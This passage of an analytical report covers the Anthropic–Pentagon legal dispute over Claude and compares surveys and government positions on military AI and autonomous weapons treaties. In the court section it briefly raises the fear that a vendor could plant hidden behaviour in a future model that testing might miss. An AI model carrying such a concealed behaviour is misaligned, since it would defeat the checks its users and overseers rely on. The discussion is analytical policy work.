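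The Pentagon has a good case that elected governments, not companies, should make military decisions. That doesn't oblige a company to sell a government everything it wants, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Whether the government could do more than switch suppliers was a harder question.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he might label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is indispensable.

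Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 4 March, after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims in the California case. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. Anthropic had shown that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"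 model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon could still choose its own vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

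The fear that Katsas describes is partly about future versions of Claude, so showing that Anthropic can't tamper with a model already in use doesn't fully answer it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss a hidden behaviour in any company's model. Anthropic differed from other AI companies in refusing to accept the contract and publicly criticising the Pentagon, and the two courts disagreed about whether that was enough.

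On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision leaves other American firms at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

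If the Pentagon wins, suppliers will have a strong reason to accept "any lawful use". A win for Anthropic would protect companies that refuse, but the Pentagon could still reject their terms and buy from a company with fewer objections.

### What surveys find about trust

Public trust in civilian AI divides states differently from the votes on weapons. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with 57% willing in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. The emerging group includes Brazil and Mexico, which want a weapons treaty soon, and India, which does not. New Zealand and the United States are both in the advanced group but take opposite sides in the treaty debate.

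People also trust some governments more than others to regulate AI well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

### AI in policing

Police use of AI is a closer parallel to military use, because in both cases the state may use force against someone software has picked out. Jungherr's *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* presents results from the same January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that covered military AI. Respondents judged six police uses, including live facial recognition, border surveillance and crime prediction. Jungherr reports broadly permissive attitudes to many state uses of AI, even in Germany, where support was lower than elsewhere. People who thought AI benefits society were more likely to support its use by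 both police and armed forces. Trust in institutions and worries about security also affected views of policing.

Other surveys find majority support too, though their questions differ.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2024 | Over 3,000 people in 10 European countries | Nearly 75% support AI use by police and the military |
| CENTRIC, April–June 2025 | 10,114 people in the United Kingdom | 61.3% support police use of AI |
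| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | 2,200 adults in the United States | 76% worry that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance |

Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* reports that support in the IE University survey was highest in Romania (84.7%) and Poland (84%), while opposition reached about 32% in France and Spain. The survey combined police and military uses, so Poles who wanted better air defence and those who wanted more police cameras could have given the same answer. The figures therefore can't show whether the threat from Russia explains the higher support in Romania and Poland.

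The British figure comes from CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey that included teenagers. It also found that 64% thought AI makes the police more capable, while 12.4% thought the opposite. Rocco's *New Poll* (2026) reports the American result for a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. The American question was about a danger, and people can worry about surveillance and still want detectives to search video faster.

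Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a survey in which almost 70% supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests.

China does stand out in at least one study. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. The three populations accepted ordinary surveillance about equally, but Chinese participants were more accepting of AI-powered surveillance and saw less risk in it. A general tolerance for being watched therefore doesn't explain the gap. Europeans and Americans barely differed, despite their very different laws. In all three places, the least popular system was one that publicly shamed offenders. Chinese respondents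 may be less willing to criticise something they associate with the government, which could exaggerate their support.

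## Do publics differ as much as their governments do?

Publics seem to disagree about military AI much less than governments do. In the January 2026 survey that covered policing and armed forces, Jungherr and colleagues found that people within each country differed far more than the national averages did. In all nine countries, people gave the lowest rating to a machine that kills without human involvement.

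The governments of these countries differ more than their publics do. When the UN voted on autonomous weapons in 2025, Britain, France and Germany voted yes, the United States voted no and China abstained. The comparison is indirect, because survey respondents judged whether particular uses of AI were appropriate, not whether their government should sign a treaty. Someone could dislike a weapon and still think a ban would restrain only honest countries.

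### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differ in whether the AI is directly involved in killing and in how much it does by itself.

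| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people plan | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Advises people during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using live data |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

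The lethal and non-lethal uses overlap somewhat, since an army that finds a supply route may well bomb it, but average support was higher for the non-lethal uses in every country. The gap was especially large in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan, where people were more favourable to military AI overall. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more of the task.

Even fully autonomous lethal force received a favourable average rating in every country surveyed except the United Kingdom, where it averaged 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper gives the scale's midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4, so the British average was slightly unfavourable. Britain's government nevertheless thinks existing law is enough. In France and Germany, whose governments want negotiations, respondents on average rated such force slightly more appropriate than not.

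These ratings probably overstate how acceptable people find autonomous weapons in general. The question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, so respondents might have pictured something like the guns that protect ships from missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to meet more principled opposition. A drone that hunts for people in a town would probably have been rated much lower.

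### What it means that 5% of the variance lies between countries

Jungherr and colleagues found that differences between national averages accounted for about 5% of the total variance in people's answers (an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.048). The other 95% came from differences among people in the same country.

In points on the scale, the published figures imply that a national average was typically about 0.28 from the overall average, while a person was typically about 1.25 from their own country's average. Suppose one person were chosen at random from a country 0.28 points above the overall average and another from a country 0.28 points below it. If answers follow a bell curve, the person from the more supportive country would be more supportive than the other about 62% of the time. With no national difference, it would be 50%.

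A small gap can still produce opposite majorities. If those two countries were on either side of the scale's midpoint, about 59% of people would lean in favour in one and 41% in the other. In this survey, however, nearly all the averages were on the favourable side.

The 5% is also less exact than it looks. People in different countries may use a rating scale differently. For example, a German might choose 5 where a Chinese respondent with the same opinion would choose 6. The researchers tested for this, and the results supported comparing national averages for the lethal uses and for the non-lethal uses, but not for all six uses combined. The 5% comes from the combined ratings. Combining the uses could also hide a larger national difference over a single use, such as fully autonomous lethal force.

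### Who supports military AI

The researchers also estimated how people's other attitudes relate to their support for military AI. Each coefficient in the table is the average difference in support, in points, between two otherwise similar people who are one point apart on that attitude.

| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary ("hawkishness") | +0.17 |
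| AI is dangerous to society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.01 |

Someone who rates the benefits of AI two points higher than another person does would be about 0.9 points more supportive of its military use. This difference is about three times the typical gap between a country's average and the overall average. The questions about benefits mostly concerned civilian life, such as economic growth and better government planning. The correlation doesn't prove that enthusiasm for civilian AI causes support for military AI, since the researchers questioned everyone only once and some third attitude could explain both.

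Surprisingly, people who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more willing to let armies use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will, and that people who pay more attention to AI may see it as both more useful and more dangerous. Another possibility is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. They would appear optimistic about AI, worried about it, confident in international rules and supportive of military AI all at once. This would also help explain the result for international rules, since the researchers had expected people with less faith in those rules to be more supportive of military AI.

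Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relation to overall support for the six uses, mainly because most of them don't involve a machine deciding to kill. The relation was stronger for fully autonomous lethal force alone, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17, compared with −0.02 for all six uses. Optimism about the benefits of AI still mattered about four times as much, with a coefficient of 0.74. Campaigners who object to "killer robots" therefore have many sympathisers on that subject, but they can't assume that the same people will oppose software that recommends targets.

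Controlling for these attitudes and for age, gender and education removed about half of the variance between countries. National differences in attitudes to military AI therefore partly reflect how many people in each country are optimistic about AI or hawkish about war. Some local concerns still mattered. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI, though only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive.

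### India, Israel and Russia

The 2026 survey had no sample from Russia, India or Israel, whose governments resist a treaty, or from Ukraine, which is fighting with increasingly automated drones.

An older poll covers the first three. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the results of a 2018 survey of 18,795 people. Overall, 22% supported using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 61% opposed it. The Russian figure in the table comes from Amnesty International (2019), which campaigns for a ban.

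| Country | Support, 2018 | Oppose, 2018 | Government's position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | Reluctant to negotiate a treaty |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | Against binding rules |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | Wants a treaty soon |
| China | 32% | 60% | Favours a narrow ban |
| Mexico | 28% | 64% | Wants a treaty soon |
| United States | 24% | 52% | Against binding rules |
| Britain | 21% | 54% | Considers existing law sufficient |
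| Russia | – | 59% | Against binding rules |

In the poll, the publics most favourable to autonomous weapons were in India and Israel, whose governments resist a treaty. Elsewhere, public opinion and government policy match poorly. Brazilians were less opposed to the weapons than Americans were, yet Brazil wants a treaty and the United States doesn't. Amnesty International argued that states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion", which fits Russia and the United States much better than India.

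The poll also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the widespread use of chatbots. The Indian sample had only 576 people, and online panels in India tend to include too many educated city-dwellers. Ipsos repeated the question in 28 countries in December 2020 and found 62% opposed and 21% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned that poll. Opposition had been 56% in a 23-country poll in 2017, but the countries changed each time, so the increase may not be a real trend.

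Most people opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, but most national averages were on the favourable side in 2026. The war in Ukraine may have changed some minds, but the questions also differed. The 2026 question was about a system for defending troops, whereas in 2018 Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in general and reminded people that humans choose the targets of ordinary drones.

### What people do when the facts change

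Researchers can show how much such details matter by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In a 2015 experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Americans read about autonomous weapons used in different circumstances. Support was 61% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective.

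Most of these experiments have used only American respondents, and many have asked about attacks on terrorists, which may make people more willing to approve. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems with one experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

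Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that support was higher in China than in the other three countries, but that people in all four responded similarly to information about risk. The type of enemy made no significant difference.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier study of 999 Americans, shows how risk can change people's preferences. In its scenario, a commander on a UN-approved mission against insurgents must choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most people preferred the remote-controlled drone at first, but support shifted quickly to the autonomous one when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Telling people that military leaders would take responsibility for mistakes did not reduce their opposition, although 54% of opponents in the 2018 Ipsos poll worried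 that autonomous weapons would be "unaccountable". In the same poll, 66% of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill.

The moral objection may therefore be weaker than it looks in polls, because many people seem willing to set it aside if fewer civilians would die. But the experiment offered only two drones, both of which would kill, so someone who thinks autonomous killing is always wrong might still have chosen the less deadly one. Respondents were also given the error rates as facts, whereas armies seldom publish such figures, and people may not believe the figures they do publish.

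Scenarios can also leave out the facts that would make people object. *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, criticised an experiment by Michael Horowitz for not mentioning unwanted side effects or moral concerns. It compared the experiment with research on nuclear weapons. One study had found that Americans became more willing to use these weapons when they were militarily useful. When other researchers repeated that study and added information about enemy civilians, willingness depended greatly on how many would be harmed.

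### American opinion and foreign rivals

Americans also change their minds about AI-enabled autonomous weapons when rivals have them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup poll that asked whether the United States should develop these weapons, then asked again, supposing other countries had developed them first.

| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
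| No mention of other countries | 39% | 48% |
| Other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. These Americans fit the restraint model's middle case, where it makes sense to hold back only if the rival does too.

Most people did not change sides, however. If nobody moved the other way, about one American in seven switched to supporting the weapons, while about a third remained opposed. The poll also didn't offer the option treaty supporters would prefer, an agreement that neither side will build the weapons. But Americans may find the second question more realistic than the first, since 87% thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years.

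Many Americans also distinguish between developing AI weapons and using them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 American adults in which 49% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment. In the same poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The poll took place on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

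If the 79% meant their answer literally, they want a stricter rule than the Pentagon's, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every strike. But some of them might make an exception for a ship defending itself against missiles.

A March 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has a different wording problem, because it asked about two issues in one question. It found that 66% of respondents wanted the military to have safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A person who cared only about surveillance would probably have said yes as well.

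### Can people in China and Russia answer freely?

China's public appears unusually supportive of military AI in the 2018 poll, the 2026 survey and the four-country experiment. Some of this support could reflect caution, because respondents may wonder who will see their answers, and calling a military use of AI inappropriate can sound like criticism of the armed forces.

It isn't clear which answer about autonomous weapons would be politically safe for a Chinese respondent. China's government says that people must keep control of weapons, so a citizen could oppose fully autonomous ones and still agree with official policy. In 2018, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed them, a larger share than in Britain or the United States.

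Taiwan is a useful comparison with China because it is a democracy, so censorship by Beijing can't explain its people's answers. They also gave military AI relatively high ratings in 2026, with a relatively small gap between lethal and non-lethal uses. People in both places live with the possibility of a war over Taiwan, and both have large technology industries, which might make them more open to military AI. But the two publics could have given similar answers for different reasons.

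Experiments partly protect against this problem. Suppose honest Chinese support for an autonomous drone averages 3 points, and rises to 4 when people learn that it makes fewer mistakes. If caution adds one point to every answer, researchers will see 4 and 5. Both averages are a point too high, but the difference between them is still correct. This makes the similar reaction to risk in *Mind over Metal* more trustworthy than the higher level of support in China. The method would fail if cautious people always gave the answer they thought was safe, whatever they learned about the drone.

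Researchers can also measure caution directly with a "list experiment". They ask people in one group how many of three harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. Another group gets the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "the army should not use autonomous weapons". If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. If a much smaller share agreed when asked directly, that would suggest people were hiding their opinions.

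Even a list experiment could not undo the effect of censorship on what people know. Someone who has read only favourable reports about the army's technology may sincerely support it, and the survey would then measure an opinion that the government had helped to form by controlling the news.

There is less evidence from Russia. In March 2022 Russia made it an offence to "discredit" the armed forces, so respondents have good reason to be careful when answering questions about the war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* reports research in which using robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that robots will make wars more popular by keeping soldiers safe, but it doesn't show whether Russians approve of the robots themselves.

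### Automation bias across countries

A task with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether the wing in a picture belongs to a friendly aircraft, is less vulnerable to censorship because governments have no official position on the answer. Horowitz and Kahn gave such a task to 9,000 adults in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The samples were representative in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but included only city-dwellers in China and Russia.

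They and Laura Resnick Samotin later repeated this aircraft experiment with cadets at West Point. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI's or analyst's advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This bias levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

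Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 people in the sample answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so a strong background in this experiment mostly meant having used AI or heard a lot about it. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more vulnerable to bad advice, which matters for any army that plans to give thousands of soldiers a targeting tool after a few hours of training.

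### What officers think

The West Point cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the young, university-educated members of the public they were compared with. Each figure in the table is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| I worry about the dangers of AI | +36.2 | +16.2 |
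| AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. However, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, so military education may explain only part of the gap.

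More senior officers have similar reservations. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The officers judged a series of imaginary systems whose features varied at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affected the officers' trust, even if they couldn't have explained it themselves.

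Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, when it was precise and when people kept some control over it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that soldiers uncritically leave decisions to machines, though officers answering a survey in a classroom have more time to think critically than they would in a crisis.

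International oversight in particular, but also oversight in general, increased the officers' trust. Two years later, by contrast, their government told the UN that global governance of military AI would violate American sovereignty. Trust in this study meant expecting a system to work reliably, so the officers were not endorsing a treaty. They may have thought that outside inspectors would catch faults the Pentagon had missed.

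Lushenko also cites research by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers, who considered largely the same factors as American officers when they judged military AI. Britain and the United States are close allies whose officers often train and fight together, so this agreement is weak evidence of what officers in China or Russia think.

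## Do national attitudes cause the divisions, or do interests and governments?

People in different countries think about military AI in fairly similar ways, so public opinion can't explain most of the disagreement between governments. Other common explanations are that a government is expressing a lasting national culture or identity, protecting its military interests, behaving as its political system leads it to, or following the views of whoever is in office. Each explanation leads to different predictions about which states will agree and when they will change position.

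| Explanation | Which states should agree | When a position should change |
|---|---|---|
| Culture or identity | Those with similar ideas about their place in the world | Slowly, and regardless of elections |
| Military interest | Those with similar enemies, weapons and arms industries | When threats or technology change |
| Political system | Democracies with democracies, and authoritarian states with each other | When the system itself changes |
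| Government of the day | Those whose current leaders think alike | Soon after new leaders take office |

The explanations overlap, since a state that thinks of itself as a great power will probably see freedom from outside rules as one of its interests. Cases are most useful when only one factor changes. If a country switches its vote soon after an election, while its enemies, constitution and culture stay the same, the new government is the most likely cause.

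Interest is the hardest of the four explanations to disprove. A country that is behind in AI might want a treaty that holds back the leaders, or might oppose one that would stop it from catching up. Anyone who chooses between these motives after seeing the vote will always be able to explain it by interest.

### Russia's claim to be a great power

Researchers have developed the identity explanation most fully for Russia. Since Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, Russian leaders have described their country as one of several great powers, entitled to run its own affairs and to have an equal say in how the world is governed. If Russia's diplomats in Geneva share this view, they will dislike a rule that other states wrote, whatever its effect on Russia's arsenal. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) cites work by Anna Nadibaidze that connects Russia's stories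 about AI with its constant uncertainty over whether others recognise its status.

The main evidence is what Russia wrote and said at CCW meetings between 2014 and March 2022. Its delegates at first accepted that "meaningful human control" might be useful. By 2019 they were calling it subjective and warning that some countries could use it to serve their own narrow interests. They had similarly complained that the definitions in the treaty banning cluster munitions favoured states that wanted to keep a technical advantage.

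Identity could also help explain why Russia opposed even a voluntary code of conduct. If Russia cared only about its military position, and thought it was behind the United States and China in AI, it might have supported limits that slowed them down. But a purely strategic government could also have opposed the code if it expected its rivals to cheat, or if its arms manufacturers had lobbied against limits.

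Researchers using this approach read papers and listen to recordings for patterns of meaning, then relate those patterns to a country's wider foreign policy. This can show that diplomats express an idea consistently, but not that Russia would have acted differently without the idea, because there is no otherwise identical Russia to compare.

Later events are a somewhat better test. In March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia held up the expert group over procedure and complained that European restrictions discriminated against its delegates. In November 2026 it stalled the review conference over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Concern for its standing might well explain this behaviour, as might a simple wish to waste time.

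The last night of that conference is more revealing, because Russia kept objecting after the promise of binding rules had been removed from the text. This suggests that Russia had other motives besides protecting particular weapons. It may have resented any outside rules, or feared that a voluntary text would later become a treaty.

### How Chinese and American documents imagine the weapons

Bächle and Bareis (2022), in *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play*, applied a similar method to 25 American and 13 Chinese documents, nearly all from 2011 to 2021. They read the documents as "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared public visions of a future that technology should help to bring about. In their account, the American documents present the United States as a leading power that is losing its military advantage and needs technology to keep it. The Chinese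 documents present China as a once-weaker country that now expects to compete for the lead, while promising never to seek hegemony.

Bächle and Bareis argue that the American and Chinese governments also benefit from how they define an autonomous weapon, because each definition leaves room to develop the weapons that the country wants. The American definition is broad enough to cover Phalanx, the automatic gun that has defended ships since the 1980s, so new weapons that learn can look like a continuation of a technology that caused little controversy. China's definition is so narrow that almost no weapon meets it.

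If officials choose their definitions to protect weapons programmes, interests explain most of the division, and national visions mainly supply the language. The researchers say the ambiguity is deliberate, but the documents alone can't establish that. Officials who disagreed with each other could also have produced a vague definition.

The method makes it easy to read too much into small changes in wording. Bächle and Bareis treat a change from "potential U.S. adversaries" to "U.S. competitors" between two editions of the *Defense Primer* as a carefully planned hardening of American rhetoric. But the *Defense Primer* is written by analysts at the Congressional Research Service, who inform legislators and don't set government policy. "Competitors" also sounds milder than "adversaries".

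Neither researcher speaks Chinese, so they relied on translations of official documents. They point out that these are suitable for studying what China tells foreigners but are a poor guide to what Chinese officers tell each other. They also mention that Mandarin has no direct equivalent of "autonomous weapon". Part of the gap between the two definitions could therefore come from language.

### What three governments mean by trust

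Schmid and colleagues found a lot of agreement in how official documents from the United States, China and the European Union describe AI. If national cultures drove the disagreement over military AI, these descriptions should be very different. The study covered 31 policy documents from 2015 to 2023, 11 each from the United States and China and nine from the European Union. Two researchers labelled passages by what they implied about how people should work with AI and what future it should bring. All three governments presented AI as a useful tool with manageable risks, and as a source of military or strategic strength.

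They differed more over how to make AI trustworthy. China concentrated on fixing technical flaws so that systems behave predictably. The United States emphasised testing, along with explanations that help operators understand a system's decisions. The EU gave more weight to human oversight, including the power to override a system. American documents also presented AI as a teammate, whereas a 2018 Chinese report called it a "super assistant".

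Schmid and colleagues think these visions help governments maintain "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, rather than physical safety. For example, a government that publishes a plan for trustworthy AI can see itself as a competent protector of its people. But the same plan might also call for military superiority, which could worry a rival and make everyone less safe.

The study is less informative about weapons than about AI in general. Only six of the 31 documents are specifically about military AI, and four of those are American. The researchers each labelled half the documents and then discussed unclear cases, so they couldn't measure how often they would have labelled the same passage differently. Governments also write strategies partly to promote AI, so they are unlikely to describe it as useless or uncontrollable.

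Still, the study is evidence against the idea that states disagree about autonomous weapons because their officials have deeply different attitudes to technology. Officials who trust machines for similar reasons can disagree about a treaty if their states have different rivals, or if they expect the treaty to restrict their own state more than others.

### The American change of vote

The United States voted for the annual resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against it in 2025, the first year of a new administration. Its culture, political system and main rivals had barely changed. Changes to the resolution's text don't easily explain the switch either, since the 2025 version was more cautious than the one the United States had supported.

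American diplomats largely explained their opposition to the separate resolution on military AI when they told the committee that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to "assert control over AI", although it welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN.

The administration also changed votes that had nothing to do with AI. In 2025 the United States was the only country to oppose the resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It had last done so in 2020, during Trump's first term. The United States also abstained on a nuclear disarmament resolution, partly because of references to gender and the UN's development goals. So the vote on autonomous weapons looks like part of a wider change in how the government treated the UN.

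American policy on autonomous weapons changed less than the vote did. Two weeks before the vote, in *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the US delegate called the Geneva expert group the best forum for the subject, welcomed Czechia as the eleventh state to endorse a set of draft articles on the weapons, and encouraged others to join. Administrations of both parties have resisted a binding treaty. The administration in office therefore best explains the change of vote, while military interest better explains the policy that continued.

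Americans have traditions of both distrusting international organisations and building them. A defender of the identity explanation could say that Trump revived the old tradition of distrust, but we can't predict from national identity alone which tradition will prevail in a given year.

The view that interests cause the divisions is easier to defend. The Arms Control Association connects the votes on military AI with Trump's aim of "global dominance" in the technology, and with technology executives' complaints that even mild international controls threaten their work. A new president can change which interests a government responds to, even if the country's military situation stays the same.

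### Why the United States and Russia resist the same treaty

The United States and Russia have very different political systems, but both oppose binding rules and want to keep the talks in the CCW, where either can block a decision. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributes the weak agreement of November 2026 to opposition from big arms producers such as these two. Military interest is the simplest explanation for their shared position, since both develop weapons that a treaty might restrict.

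An arms industry can't fully explain a state's position, though. France exports many weapons and still wants negotiations. Belarus isn't a leading developer of autonomous weapons, but it has voted against the resolutions with Russia, its close ally, which suggests that alliances matter too.

The similarity between the United States and Russia is also partly recent. According to the UN record of the 2023 meeting, Russia announced that it would vote against the first resolution and, separately, against four of its paragraphs. In 2024 it voted against the second resolution and ten of its paragraphs, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolution's aim "unacceptable". The United States supported both resolutions. In those years it opposed a treaty, as Russia did, but it did not oppose discussing one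 at the UN.

Talk of sovereignty is weak evidence of a specifically Russian attitude, because American diplomats have also objected to UN rules in the name of national sovereignty. Identity may still matter, since the two countries could plausibly have reached the same position for different reasons, Russia to be recognized as an equal and the United States to stay ahead.

The idea that political systems determine positions on a treaty has the weakest support. India and Israel, both democracies, have also resisted negotiations, while authoritarian Egypt has supported the UN's work on autonomous weapons. Defenders of this explanation can reply that political systems affect disclosure much more than votes. The United States publishes more of its rules than Russia does, and its officials must answer to Congress and the courts. Democracy gives people more ways to find out what their government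 is doing and to object.

### China's narrow ban

Military interest explains China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons well, since that definition protects the weapons China is developing. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion, questioning whether China's stated concerns about human dignity and moral responsibility were genuine.

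Bächle and Bareis connect the definition with a Chinese military doctrine from 2003, the "Three Warfares". Its three parts are psychological pressure on opponents, influence over public opinion, and the use of law to expand China's freedom of action while limiting its rivals'. The proposed ban fits the legal part, but that doesn't prove officials were following the doctrine. Many governments would write a definition that protected their own weapons even without such a doctrine.

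China's interest in protecting its weapons doesn't explain why it proposed a ban at all, since the United States has the same interest and simply opposes binding rules. China may care more about appearing to be a responsible power that favours arms control, especially to the many developing countries that want a treaty. If so, its identity, or at least the image it wants to present, influenced the choice. A defender of the interest explanation could answer that a good reputation is itself useful, and that China has to give up very little to gain this one.

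China's votes also count against the idea that authoritarian governments vote as a group. China abstains on the autonomous weapons resolutions that Russia opposes, and it supported the 2025 resolution on military AI that Russia voted against. Whether China's position depends on who is in government is harder to test, because Xi Jinping has led the country for as long as it has used this definition.

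### Ukraine's support for common principles

Immediate military need alone does not determine a state's position. Jamming pushes Ukraine to automate its drones, yet it has not resisted international principles as firmly as Russia has. It has warned the UN about immature AI in weapons, and it accepted the experts' text of September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to that text, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune. Those 128 countries are the CCW's entire membership, including Russia.

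Ukraine's behaviour counts against the simplest version of the interest explanation, in which any army that needs a weapon opposes all rules about it. But Ukraine has other interests too. It depends on European support, wants limits on Russian weapons, and gives up little by accepting general principles. It did not vote on the 2025 resolution, which referred to future negotiations. Together, these choices suggest that it wants to support its partners without accepting a rule that could ground its drones.

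Ukraine's identity and political system could also explain its behaviour. It is a democracy that wants to join the EU, and its leaders have good reason to distinguish their conduct from Russia's. Because so many explanations predict the same behaviour, we can't learn much from Ukraine about which is right. A more informative case would be a wartime government that accepted a restriction that hampered its war effort, even though its allies hadn't asked for one.

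### Are democracies at an ethical disadvantage?

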